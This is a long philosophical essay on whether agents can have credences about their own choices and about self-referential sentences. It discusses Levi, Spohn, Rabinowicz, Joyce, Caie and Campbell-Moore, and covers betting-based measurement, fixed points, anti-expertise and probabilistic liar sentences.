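If Ann is indifferent between walking and driving, a bet can't reveal what she believed before it was offered, however small the prize. In this case d = 0, so the formula gives a revealed credence of 1 for any prize. She would pay the full 10 for a ticket on driving, and would have paid the same for a ticket on walking if the observer had offered that instead. Yet before either offer she may have thought she was equally likely to walk or drive.

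### Does someone who is choosing have a credence about her choice?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi drew a more radical conclusion from cases like this. They argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, as Levi put it, meaning that while an agent is deciding what to do, she should have no credences about which option she will take.

An example from *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) shows why this is attractive. A friend tells you that he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that there are better uses for the money, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He seems to be speculating about something that is his to decide. Still, he does have a credence about what he will do. His mistake seems to be relying on it instead of making up his mind.

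The thesis covers only choices the agent is making now. Levi accepted that Ann could have a credence today about how she will travel next week. So suppose it is now morning and she is deciding whether to take her car keys.

Spohn argues that Ann's willingness to bet on driving depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds. She will pay 8 for a ticket that pays 12 if she drives, because her gain of 4 is more than the 3 she loses by driving. She won't pay 4 for a ticket that pays 6, because a gain of 2 is less than that loss. Each ticket costs two thirds of its prize, so someone whose bets were guided by credence would buy both or neither. Ann therefore has no betting rate for driving, and Spohn concludes that she has no credence in it either.

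In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz points out that the argument assumes she is certain she will drive once she has bought the ticket. If she thinks there is a 20% chance she will set off on foot out of habit, the ticket that pays 10 is worth only 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 to her. And an agent who was certain of always acting rationally could predict her own choice, which the thesis is meant to rule out.

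He then repairs the argument so that it requires only that the offer make Ann think she is more likely to drive. An offer that changes her credence can't measure what it was before. But the repaired argument seems to imply that she has no credences about driving next week either, because a ticket on driving next week would also give her a reason to drive. Rabinowicz considers a way out, in which Ann knows that she will forget the ticket as soon as she buys it and will find out only afterwards whether she has won. The ticket then gives her no reason to drive next week, so her price can reflect her credence. This doesn't work for a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget the ticket.

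Levi argued differently. If someone offers Ann a ticket that costs 9 and pays 10 if she walks, walking with the ticket is worth 3 + 1 = 4, walking without it is worth 3, driving without it is worth 0, and driving with it is worth −9. She should therefore buy the ticket and walk, as she should at any price below 10. This makes her betting rate for walking 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will walk.

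Levi also held that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't take it. Driving would then be unavailable to Ann, and a rule telling her to choose the better option would exclude nothing. The same would be true of every choice, so principles of rational choice would be empty. To avoid this, Levi gave up the credences.

Rabinowicz objects that Ann may be willing to walk and buy the ticket without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to pull out and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will pull out. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that Ann controls both whether she walks and whether she buys the ticket, so she can't be in doubt about whether she will walk. If she didn't control how she travelled, she could have a credence about it, but then she wouldn't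 be deliberating about it.

This is a fair description of someone who is choosing, but it also explains why we can't infer anything from Ann's price of 10 about what she expected before the offer. Levi himself says that the betting rate of someone who is deliberating doesn't reveal a degree of belief. He adds that his argument always assumed credences equal betting rates. He accepts that Ann can coherently have credences about her options, but thinks they would be useless because she can't use them to work out which option is best.

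### What is left of the argument?

Both sides therefore accept that Ann's price for a ticket on her own choice doesn't measure her belief. The argument that she therefore has no such belief is much weaker. Rabinowicz concludes that the link between credences and betting rates is looser than people thought. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes the philosopher Jim Joyce, who similarly says the argument doesn't show that such credences are incoherent, "only that they are difficult to measure".

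In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek also rejects several steps of Levi's argument about empty principles. A rational agent need not be certain that she will act rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet know which option is best, and she deliberates to find out. Someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white, so the white remains an option.

He also points out how many other judgements we would have to give up on Spohn and Levi's view. While choosing your wine, for example, you can judge that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. Or suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you believe that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If your credence that she will worry is 0.3, then your credence that you will go to Iraq is also 0.3. So on their view, you can't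 have a credence about whether she will worry until you have chosen your holiday.

This connection suggests a way to measure the credence that Spohn and Levi deny. Suppose Ann's sister faces the same choice this morning. Ann thinks her sister will drive with probability 0.8 if Ann drives and 0.2 if Ann walks, because they usually think alike. While Ann is still undecided, the observer finds that she values a unit bet on her sister's driving at 0.35. If a is her credence that she will drive herself, then

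0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.35

and a is 0.25. The sister is a proxy, like the drug trial in Tsakas's example. A defender of the thesis would have to say that Ann can't price a ticket on her sister while she is making up her own mind, and there seems to be no reason to believe that.

The ticket on her sister gives Ann no reason to drive if her choice has no effect on her sister's. But some agents would choose as if there were an effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised learning agents that predict their own actions along with what they will observe. They choose the action with the best expected outcome, counting the action itself as evidence about what else will happen. Such an agent will cooperate with an exact copy of itself even in a game where each player gains by betraying the other, because its own cooperation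 is a sign that the copy will cooperate. If Ann reasoned like this, a ticket that paid 10 if her sister drove would make driving worth an extra (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 to her. She would then drive because of the ticket, so the proxy would fail too.

Rabinowicz also designed a bet that should not change Ann's reasons for or against driving. She agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 10 if she drives, without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or issue it. Suppose her credence that she will drive is 0.2. At a price of 3, she would lose 1 on average by buying, and at a price of 1, she would lose 1 on average by issuing. If she has no idea which side she will be on and judges the deal by the worse of the two, she will accept only a price of 2. But if she suspects she is more likely to be the buyer, the deal gives her a reason to drive. Rabinowicz admits that nobody is likely to measure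 credences this way in practice.

Levi's claim that these credences would be useless is harder to dismiss, because Ann shouldn't choose to walk on the grounds that she probably will. But a credence that is useless for making that choice can still exist, and Rabinowicz adds that it may have other uses. For instance, if Ann thinks she is very unlikely to cycle, she needn't spend long considering whether to.

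Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. In Ramsey's theory, a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. A gamble on your own present choice only adds a reward to one of your options, so the theory has no place for a credence about that choice. But if an agent carries a phone that predicts his choices from his past behaviour, and we count its predictions as part of him, then he has credences about what he is about to do. Even on the widest version of the definitional view, Ann may have a credence about how she will travel, because all her choices count, including her bet on her sister.

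Vavova describes a different version of the thesis, on which people who are deciding what to do shouldn't take into account evidence about what they are likely to do. That would explain what is wrong with the man and his windfall without denying that he has a credence. Joyce holds a similar view. He thinks a rational agent can legitimately ignore such evidence, because her beliefs about her own decisions can make themselves true.

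### Can an action be a belief that makes itself true?

Joyce's account builds on an idea from the philosopher David Velleman. Most beliefs have to follow the evidence. But if Ann knows that being sure she will walk will make her walk, and that being sure she will drive will make her drive, she can adopt either belief and be right. Velleman called this epistemic freedom. In Joyce's model, Ann becomes more confident that she will decide to walk as walking comes to seem better, and she has made her decision once she is certain. It would be wishful thinking to become more confident of sunshine because sunshine seemed better, but Ann's confidence that she will decide to walk creates evidence that she will.

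For a given sentence, let b(c) be the probability that it would be true if the agent's credence in it were c. A fixed point is a credence c for which b(c) = c, so it remains correct after accounting for its own effect on the sentence's probability.

| Sentence | b(c) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow | 0.7, whatever c is | 0.7 |
| The robot's motor will run | 1 if c is above 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
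| The man will clear the chasm | c | Every credence from 0 to 1 |

Believing it will rain doesn't affect whether it does, so the evidence determines a single correct credence. The robot's motor starts whenever the robot is more than 75% confident that the motor will start. The third row is based on an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which a man is about to jump across a chasm and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed.

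Suppose the robot knows exactly how its motor works. If its credence that the motor will run is 0, the motor stays off, and if its credence is 1, the motor runs, so the robot is right either way. A credence of 0.5 would be a mistake, because the motor would certainly stay off. So evidence about the wiring rules out everything except 0 and 1, but it doesn't support one over the other. A scoring rule like Nyarko and Schotter's would pay the same for both, so it wouldn't help either.

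The choice between fixed points has to depend on something else, most obviously what the agent wants. Under fixed-point decision theory, an agent should consider only fixed points and pick the one with the highest expected utility. The theory needs no separate list of actions, because an action is just an event that depends on the agent's belief about it. Ann has two fixed points, being certain that she will walk and being certain that she will drive. Walking is worth 3 more, so she becomes certain that she will walk. When she holds the ticket that pays 10, driving is worth 7 more, so she becomes certain that she will drive. The prize changes what she is certain she will do, even though she has learned nothing new about the roads or her knee.

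An observer can therefore infer such a belief correctly and still be wrong about what it is based on. If the man at the chasm would pay up to 90p for a bet that pays £1 if he clears it, his credence is probably 0.9, as long as the bet itself doesn't change his confidence. But this doesn't show that he has good evidence about the chasm's width. Another man with the same physical ability and the same view of the chasm could have a credence of 0.2 and be just as accurate.

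Some fixed points are also more stable than others. Suppose the man's chance of success is 3c² − 2c³ instead of c. The fixed points are then 0, 0.5 and 1. If his credence is 0.6, his chance is about 0.65. If he notices this and raises his credence to 0.65, his chance becomes about 0.72, and further corrections take his credence towards 1. If he starts at 0.4, the same process takes it towards 0. A credence of 0.5 is accurate but unstable, because after any small change, further corrections would move it farther from 0.5.

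This makes it hard for an agent to learn what it can control. If a robot has credence 0 that its motor will run, the motor stays off and the robot's prediction is correct every day. The robot never gets evidence that a different belief would have started the motor. A person who is sure she can't speak in public may be in the same position.

A group can also get stuck. In an example from *foreacting agents*, traders bet on whether an agent will do something terrible. The agent will do it if the market's probability is anywhere from 1% to 100%, and won't if it is 0%. If the probability is already 100%, each trader may wish it were 0%, but a lone trader who bets on 0% will lose money.

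A closely related theory, active inference, treats goals as beliefs too. It describes an agent as holding an artificially high credence that it will get what it wants, then acting to make that credence accurate. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She initially thinks she is 25% likely to train, so her credence in winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. If her goal raises that credence to 0.28, she can make it consistent by becoming 75% likely to train. But if all she wants is to win, she should train for certain. If the goal raised her credence to 0.5, even training for certain would not justify it, and she would have to distort her other beliefs to fit. If an observer then asked for her chances of winning, her answer would mix what she expects with what she wants.

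One can also doubt that decisions are beliefs. According to Liu and Price, Ramsey thought that we form the intention first and then the belief about what we will do. If Ann plans to go to the beach this evening, her belief that she will go probably comes from her decision to go. That belief can also turn out to be false if she catches a cold or doesn't feel like going when evening comes. Few human beliefs about future actions guarantee their own truth, and someone who hasn't decided to gamble can still be sure that he will. Joyce's account is more plausible for the moment of choice than for plans made days ahead.

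Fixed-point decision theory also requires that a fixed point exist. At least one does if b changes smoothly with c. There may be none if b jumps, as it would for the rebel in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), who tries to do the opposite of whatever he predicts he will do.

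## What happens when a sentence is about the agent's own belief in it?

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas argued that people can't be machines, because a person can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true although the machine can't prove it. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he undermines his own assertion, because he is claiming that he can't consistently make it. So he can't consistently assert the sentence, which makes it true, and other people can assert it consistently.

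Lucas may still believe it. An observer who relied only on what Lucas was willing to assert would miss the belief, but a bet might reveal it, since placing a bet isn't an assertion.

A person's belief can also determine whether a sentence is true. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Greaves, who also described the man at the chasm. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and she is hopeless at pretending. So she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

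Suppose Alice's credence that she will get the promotion is 0.3. Then she will get it. If she knows how her boss thinks and knows her own credence, she should become certain that she will get it, and then she won't. Unlike the man at the chasm, who could be right with any credence, Alice has no credence that would be right. Her chance of promotion, b(c), is 1 when her credence c is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so b(c) never equals c and there is no fixed point.

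Logicians could ban sentences that refer to their own probability from their formal languages. Campbell-Moore argues that this would also exclude many ordinary statements, since a general claim about everything someone believes may cover that person's belief in the claim itself. The ban would not help Alice anyway, because her problem comes from her boss, not from the grammar of a sentence.

### A sentence about her bets

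This invented example adapts Whiteley's sentence from assertions to bets. Let D be the sentence "Nora never buys a unit bet on D at a positive price." Suppose Nora understands D, wants money and thinks before she trades.

If Nora buys a ticket on D for any positive price x, her purchase makes D false, so the ticket pays nothing and she loses x, whatever she believed beforehand. She can see this, so she never buys one. D is therefore true, and she can be certain of it if she is sure that she will remain sensible.

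Her buying price for D is £0, although her credence in it is 1. Her selling price is £1, because issuing a ticket isn't buying one, so D would stay true and she would owe the holder £1.

A visitor who can't read the sentence on the ticket and refuses to risk a penny on it would set the same prices as Nora. He won't pay anything for the ticket, because it might be worthless, and he won't issue one for less than £1, because he might have to pay out. An observer who has only the prices therefore can't tell whether someone is certain of D, like Nora, or has no opinion about it, like the visitor.

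Her buying price would be no more informative if she were less sure of D. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will one day buy a ticket on D without thinking. Her credence in D is then 0.9 and her selling price falls to 90p, but her buying price is still 0, as it would be if her credence were 0.2.

Small stakes removed the distortion in Ann's bets on driving to work, but they don't help here, because any purchase by Nora makes D false. If the ticket pays 1p and costs half a penny, she loses half a penny. Making a hundred offers and playing out one at random doesn't help either. If she agrees to pay x and the observer picks that offer, she has bought a ticket and loses x. If he picks another, she gains nothing, so the agreement costs her x/100 on average.

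The observer could use Anscombe and Aumann's method instead. He offers Nora a choice between two free tickets, one that pays £100 if D is true and one that pays £100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If taking a free ticket doesn't count as buying one, she will choose the ticket on D even when 99 of the balls are red, and the observer will correctly infer that her credence in D is above 0.99.

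But we can easily change D so that this fails too. Let D′ be "Nora never gives up anything of value for a bet on D′." With a single red ball in the urn, the bet on red is worth £1 on average. If she gives that up for the ticket on D′, she makes D′ false and gets nothing, so she takes the bet on red. The method then assigns her a credence below 0.01 in D′, even though she is certain of it.

None of this casts doubt on Nora's belief in D. She can say that D is true, explain why, and advise her sister to pay 99p for a ticket on it. The woman in Eriksson and Rabinowicz's example, who was almost sure that she wouldn't gamble today, was in a similar position, and so was Nora when she refused to pay for a ticket on Gödel's sentence G. In each case, the agent has the belief, but the price she is willing to pay for a bet doesn't reveal it.

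### A sentence about her credence

Let H be the sentence "Nora's credence in H is at most 1/2." Like Alice's promotion, H depends on a credence, but H is also true when that credence is exactly 1/2. Suppose for now that Nora trades at her credences, as De Finetti assumed.

| Credence in H | Is H true? | The trade that loses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | She issues a ticket for nothing and pays out £1 | £1 |
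| 0.5 | Yes | She issues a ticket for 50p and pays out £1 | 50p |
| 0.6 | No | She buys a ticket for 60p and gets nothing | 60p |
| 1 | No | She buys a ticket for £1 and gets nothing | £1 |

The smallest loss is 50p, at a credence of 0.5. In an ordinary Dutch book, the bookmaker needs to know only Nora's prices. Here, he also has to know that H depends on her credence, so that he can choose the right side of the bet. If he chose the wrong side, she would gain the amount she would otherwise have lost.

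Campbell-Moore proves a general theorem about self-undermining sentences like H, which are false if the agent is certain of them and true if she is certain of their negations. The theorem covers any such sentence whose truth depends only on her credences in it and its negation. If she trades at those credences, whatever they are, she is certain to lose on at least one bet taken by itself.

The proof starts by supposing that she doesn't lose. A ticket on a true sentence is worth exactly 1 and a ticket on a false one exactly 0. If she prices either ticket at anything else, someone can profit by buying it from her or selling it to her. So to avoid losing, she must have a credence of 1 in whichever is true, the sentence or its negation, and a credence of 0 in the other. There are then two possibilities:

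- The sentence is true and she is certain of it. But a self-undermining sentence is false when she is certain of it.
- The sentence is false and she is certain of its negation. But a self-undermining sentence is true when she is certain of its negation.

Both are impossible, so some single bet must lose her money. Since it takes only one bet, the package principle isn't to blame.

The guaranteed loss can be small, but never zero. If H were true at any credence up to 0.99, instead of up to 0.5, a credence of 0.99 would lose only 1p. The robot's sentence "The motor will run" isn't self-undermining. Being certain of it makes it true, so the robot can avoid a loss.

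The losses come from a problem that would remain even if nobody ever bet. Suppose Nora's credence in H is 0.3. If she notices this, she can see that H is true and should raise her credence to 1. If she then notices that her credence is 1, she can see that H is false and should lower her credence to 0, which makes H true again. D did not cause this problem, because her certainty of D did not make it false. Nora may have a definite credence in H at any given moment, but she could not keep it after noticing it.

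### Can it be rational to have incoherent credences?

The argument about noticing assumes introspection, meaning that an agent knows her own credences. For H, introspection conflicts with the rules of probability. If Nora's credence in H is at most 1/2, introspection makes her certain that it is, and so certain of H, which requires a credence of 1. If her credence is above 1/2, introspection makes her certain that H is false, and the rules of probability then require a credence of 0.

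So Nora must either break the rules of probability or be unsure of her own credence. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that rationality can require her to break the rules. As Campbell-Moore explains, part of his case is about accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Philosophers have used this measure to defend the rules of probability, because for any credences that break the rules, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever happens.

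Caie's objection is that "whatever happens" includes things that can't happen. We can see this by comparing some credences that Alice might have.

| Credence that she will get the promotion | Credence that she won't | Inaccuracy if she gets it | Inaccuracy if she doesn't | What will happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | She doesn't get it |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.063 | She gets it |
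| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | She doesn't get it |

The credences in the first row add up to 1.5. According to the usual argument, Alice should prefer those in the second row, which are more accurate in both columns. But if she adopted them, she would get the promotion, and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.125 to 0.563. Caie proposes that an agent should evaluate credences only by what would be true if she had them. By that standard, the first row is Alice's best option. Her best option that obeys the rules of probability is the third row, with an inaccuracy of 0.25.

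For H, which is true when the agent's credence in it is exactly 1/2, the same rule gives a credence of 1/2 in H and 0 in its negation. These add up to 1/2 instead of 1, so they also break the rules of probability.

Caie also suggests that an agent who can't avoid losing bets should keep her possible losses as small as she can, but it is hard to say what this requires. Suppose Alice has Caie's credences, 0.5 that she will get the promotion and 1 that she won't. She loses 50p on a ticket that she will get it and nothing on a ticket that she won't. If both credences were 0.5, she could lose 50p on either ticket, so this comparison favours Caie's credences. But if she buys both tickets, she is certain to get £1 back, and she pays £1.50 for them with Caie's credences but only £1 if both credences are 0.5. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences keep all three losses as small as possible.

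### Where the accuracy rule leads

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's accuracy rule because of what else it requires, and the first problem is that it doesn't protect introspection. H is the sentence "Nora's credence in H is at most 1/2". Under the rule, Nora has a credence of 1/2 in H, so H is true, but she is only 50% confident that her credence is at most 1/2. The other part of Caie's case was that introspection and the rules of probability can't both hold for such sentences, but under the accuracy rule Nora violates both.

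The rule can also require an agent to treat two obviously equivalent sentences differently. "Alice will get the promotion" and "Alice will get the promotion or 1 + 1 = 3" are true in exactly the same circumstances, and anyone who understands "or" can see it. If these are the only two sentences we score, Alice is most accurate with a credence of 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second. With a credence of 1/2 in the first, she doesn't get the promotion, so both sentences are false and the best credence in the second is 0. Elga and Rayo allowed people to miss distant implications, but Alice could easily see this one.

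A third example involves a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. If her credence is −1/4, the sentence is false and she is 1/4 away from the truth. Any credence inside the range makes the sentence true but leaves her more than 1/2 away, and a credence of 1/2 makes it false and leaves her exactly 1/2 away. So the most accurate credence is negative, at −1/4. We can require credences to lie between 0 and 1, but people had hoped that accuracy would explain why they should.

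The rule's advice also depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose a sentence is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in the negation is at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences in the sentence and its negation are serious candidates, and both make the sentence true.

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Average error | Average squared error |
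|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

The first has a lower average error, and the second has a lower average squared error. The average error is also the average loss on two single bets, one on the sentence and one on its negation. So an agent who minimises squared error, the more usual measure of accuracy, will lose more money on these bets than she has to.

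A defender of Caie's rule could accept all this, since strange sentences may call for strange credences. Campbell-Moore follows Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein in objecting to the rule's aim. They argue that a credence should fit the world, whereas the rule rewards Alice for adopting a credence because of its effect on her career.

Their alternative is to judge possible credences by the facts as they stand. If Alice's credence in her promotion is now 1/3, she is going to get it, so the most accurate credence is 1. But if she moves to 1, she isn't going to get it, and the most accurate credence is then 0. This method still favours credences that match the truth, but it gives Alice no credence to settle on.

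### Betting at odds that aren't her credences

Campbell-Moore's other way to avoid the losses is to drop the assumption that Nora trades at her credences. If Nora's credence in H is 0.3 and she knows it, she knows that H is true and that a ticket on it will pay £1, so she should pay up to £1 for a ticket and issue one for no less than £1. If she knows her credence is 0.8, she knows that H is false and should treat the ticket as worthless. If she trades this way, she loses nothing on any bet, because H depends on her credence and not on her prices.

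The fair price can also depend on something other than her credence in H. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads or Alice gets the promotion. If Alice's credence in the promotion is 0.3, she will get it and the ticket is worth £1. If her credence is 0.6, she won't get it, and the ticket is worth 50p because her credence in heads is 0.5. Campbell-Moore suggests this treatment tentatively and leaves a general rule for later work.

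The proposal undermines the betting method for these sentences. By De Finetti's method, Nora's revealed credence in H is 1 when her actual credence is 0.3, and 0 when her actual credence is 0.8. Her revealed credence is above 1/2 exactly when her actual credence isn't. An observer who knows what H is about can therefore infer from a price of £1 that her actual credence is at most 1/2. But he can't tell whether it is 0.3 or 0.1, because both give the same price.

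It is also a problem for anyone who defines credences as betting rates, since on that definition Nora couldn't have a credence of 0.3 and a price of £1. Campbell-Moore accepts this and says she doesn't think an agent's credences consist only of betting behaviour.

If Nora knows that her credence in H is 0.3, she should act as though H were true in everything she does, not just when she bets. It is then unclear what makes her credence 0.3 instead of 1. On the evidential view, some inner state could still be at 0.3, but it would no longer guide her behaviour in the way that made us call it a credence.

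The proposal doesn't work for a related sentence. Let B be "Nora's fair betting price for B is below 1/2", and consider a bet that pays £1 if B is true. If she treats 30p as the fair price, B is true and the bet is worth £1. If she treats 70p as fair, B is false and the bet is worth nothing. Separating her prices from her credences doesn't help, because B is about her prices. Campbell-Moore mentions this sentence as another way to understand the problem of choosing credences that lose as little as possible. Nora minimises her loss by setting the price at 50p, which makes B false, so she loses 50p if she buys the bet.

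### Does she simply not know what she believes?

Nora can obey the rules of probability if she gives up introspection instead. Suppose her credence in H is 0.4 but she doesn't know this. She thinks there is a 40% chance that her credence in H is at most 1/2, and a 60% chance that it is higher. Since H is true exactly when her credence in H is at most 1/2, her 0.4 credence is consistent with those beliefs.

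Philosophers have discussed this reply mostly in connection with anti-expertise. Someone is an anti-expert about a sentence if she believes it exactly when it is false. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* retells an example that goes back to Earl Conee. A neurologist has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they aren't. She is confident that her own brain isn't in that state, and then someone puts the device on her head and switches it on.

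She can be only so confident that the device has worked on her. Suppose that believing a sentence means having a credence above 1/2 in it, and that she obeys the rules of probability and knows her own credence. If her credence in the sentence is 0.8, she believes it, so she is an anti-expert about it only if it is false, and her credence that it is false is 0.2. If her credence is 0.3, she doesn't believe it, so she is an anti-expert about it only if it is true, and her credence that it is true is 0.3. Whatever her credence in the sentence, her credence that she is an anti-expert about it can't be above 1/2. Andy Egan and Adam Elga proved limits of this kind in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005).

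By this definition, Nora is an anti-expert about H, because H is true exactly when she doesn't believe it. She can work this out from the definition of H, so she should be certain that she is an anti-expert about H. If she is, and her credences obey the rules of probability, then she is wrong or unsure about what her credences are.

In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) argues that an agent who doesn't know her own credences needn't be irrational. She disagrees with philosophers who have argued that such an agent is open to a sure loss. Roush treats a belief as at least partly a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about their own dispositions. For example, someone may sincerely deny having any racial bias but repeatedly choose between otherwise identical CVs by whether the name sounds black or white. Roush concludes that he is mistaken about a fact, as he might be about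 which books he owns, and that this is ignorance rather than incoherence.

This is compatible with Campbell-Moore's theorem. If Nora's credence in H is 0.4, then H is true, and she loses 60p by selling a ticket on H for 40p. A bookmaker who knows her credence can be sure that she will lose, but Nora can't, because she thinks there is a 60% chance that her credence is above 1/2, in which case H would be false and she would keep the 40p. She is like someone who bets on a distant digit of pi against a bookmaker who has already computed it.

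If Nora is ignorant in this way, the betting method works. She trades at 40p because she has no reason to trade at any other price, and the observer correctly infers a credence of 0.4. But if he tells her that her credence is 0.4, she can see that H is true and will change her mind. She may also infer her credence from her own prices, as he did, so the measurement itself can change her belief.

### A case that needs no device and no boss

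Whether anti-expertise always involves ignorance of one's own mind depends partly on whether the agent can avoid the problem in another way. Conee thought the neurologist should suspend judgement. If she knows she has done so, she knows that she doesn't believe the sentence, and she also accepts that if she doesn't believe it, it is true. Conee would allow her to accept both premises without concluding that the sentence is true. The philosopher Roy Sorensen objected that this sets a low standard for rationality, and that an ideally attentive thinker who accepts both premises will accept the conclusion automatically.

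Sorensen advises refusing to believe that one is an anti-expert, however strong the evidence. The neurologist should sooner conclude that the device has broken, and Alice could decide that she has misjudged her boss. He compares this to the sentence "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining". This can be true, but believing it makes it false, so it is always better to reject some of the evidence for it. That sentence is less troublesome than H, though, because failing to believe it doesn't make it true, so someone who just doesn't believe it has made no mistake.

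Raleigh designed his case to block this refusal. He first considers the thought "I am in this total mental state", which is true whenever anyone thinks it, just as "I am this tall" is true whenever someone says it with a hand on top of her head. He then considers "I am not in this total mental state."

Suppose Nora is wondering whether to accept this second thought. Let M be the whole state of mind she would be in if she accepted it, including the acceptance itself. She would then be accepting that she isn't in M. If she accepts the thought, she is in M, so she has accepted something false. If she doesn't, she lacks an acceptance that M includes, so she isn't in M and the thought is true. She can work this out just by thinking, without relying on a device or boss whose reliability she could doubt. If her state of mind changes, "this" refers to a different state, and she faces the same problem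 with a different thought.

The case defeats Sorensen's reply, as far as it goes, but it doesn't completely defeat the reply from ignorance. To get from "I haven't accepted it" to "so it's true", Nora has to know that she hasn't accepted it. If she doesn't know this, she has no reason to change her mind. But her ignorance would have to be odd. People can miss a bias because it shows up only across many decisions, most of which they never compare, whereas Nora would have to be unsure whether she accepts a single thought she is considering right now. Roush shows that such ignorance is possible without incoherence, but not that everyone who considers Raleigh's thought or H has it. The instability remains for an agent who does know whether she accepts it.

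Some recent writers accept that there may be no single right answer for such an agent. *Belief and rational indeterminacy* (2021) discusses the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true", and proposes that it can be indeterminate which state of belief rationality permits. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that an agent should suspend judgement on a sentence like H, which she calls the Probabilistic Liar, and represents suspended judgement as a range of credences instead of a single one.

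An observer might find it hard to recognise this from Nora's bets. If her range for H ran from 0 to 1, and she traded only when no credence in that range made the trade a bad one, she would pay nothing for a ticket on H and issue one for no less than £1. She sets the same prices for D, even though she is certain that D is true. If the observer asked her, she would say she was certain of D, but she would have no settled credence in H to report.

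## Can such a sentence be given a probability after all?

Three assumptions made H impossible for Nora to settle: her credences obey the rules of probability, she knows what they are, and her language contains sentences about them. No agent can satisfy all three, though each looks harmless on its own.

The solutions are easier to compare with a threshold other than 1/2. Let L be "Nora's credence in L is below 0.8", and let c be her credence in L.

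The argument about H works for L as well. If c is below 0.8, Nora knows that L is true, so c is 1. If c is 0.8 or more, she knows that L is false, so c is 0. Either way, there is a contradiction. Making Nora less certain about her own mind doesn't help much. Bowen sets out a proof by Caie for a threshold of 1/2, which assumes only that Nora is more than 50% confident of the right answer about whether her credence is below the threshold. If her credence is below 1/2, she is more than 50% confident that it is, so her credence in the sentence is above 1/2. If it is 1/2 or more, she is more than 50% confident that the sentence is false, so her credence in it is below 1/2. She can avoid the contradiction only if she is no more confident of the right answer than of the wrong one.

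One solution is to give up the language in which L can be stated. It is usually replaced by a hierarchy, with one language that never mentions credences, a second for credences in sentences of the first, a third for credences in sentences of the second, and so on. L doesn't belong to any level. But a speaker may not know that a remark refers to itself. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, imagines a candidate called Smith who remarks that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was about itself, and nobody could have told this from its grammar. Logicians who find this convincing keep L and weaken one of the other two assumptions.

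### A range instead of a number

Campbell-Moore's own solution extends the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke dealt with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", by evaluating sentences in stages. "Snow is white" can be evaluated first because it doesn't mention truth. Once it has a truth value, we can evaluate "It is true that snow is white". But we would need the liar sentence's truth value before we could evaluate it, so it never gets one.

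We can picture Nora's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds with weights that add up to 1. Her credence in a sentence is at least the total weight of the worlds where it has come out true, and at most 1 minus the total weight of the worlds where it has come out false. If it rains in worlds with a total weight of 0.75 and stays dry in the rest, both limits for rain are 0.75.

L starts without a value in any world, so its probability range is 0 to 1. It could become true only if the whole range were below 0.8, and false only if the whole range were at or above 0.8. Neither condition holds, so L never gets a value and its range stays at 0 to 1. The same would happen with any other threshold between 0 and 1.

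Sentences that contain L can have narrower ranges. "A fair coin lands heads or L is true" is true in every world where the coin lands heads, so its range is 0.5 to 1. With "and" instead of "or", the range is 0 to 0.5.

This solution gives up some of the rules of probability. "L or not L" should have a credence of 1, but neither half ever gets a value, so the whole sentence also has a range of 0 to 1. L's probability is also neither below 0.8 nor at least 0.8. Campbell-Moore also develops a version closely related to representing an agent by a set of probability functions. Every function in such a set assigns "L or not L" a credence of 1, even if the functions assign L different credences.

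Introspection still holds in a modified form. If it is true that Nora's credence in a sentence is at least some number, then she is certain that it is at least that number. The modification is the phrase "it is true that". Neither "Nora's credence in L is below 0.8" nor its negation ever counts as true, so the principle doesn't require her to be certain of either.

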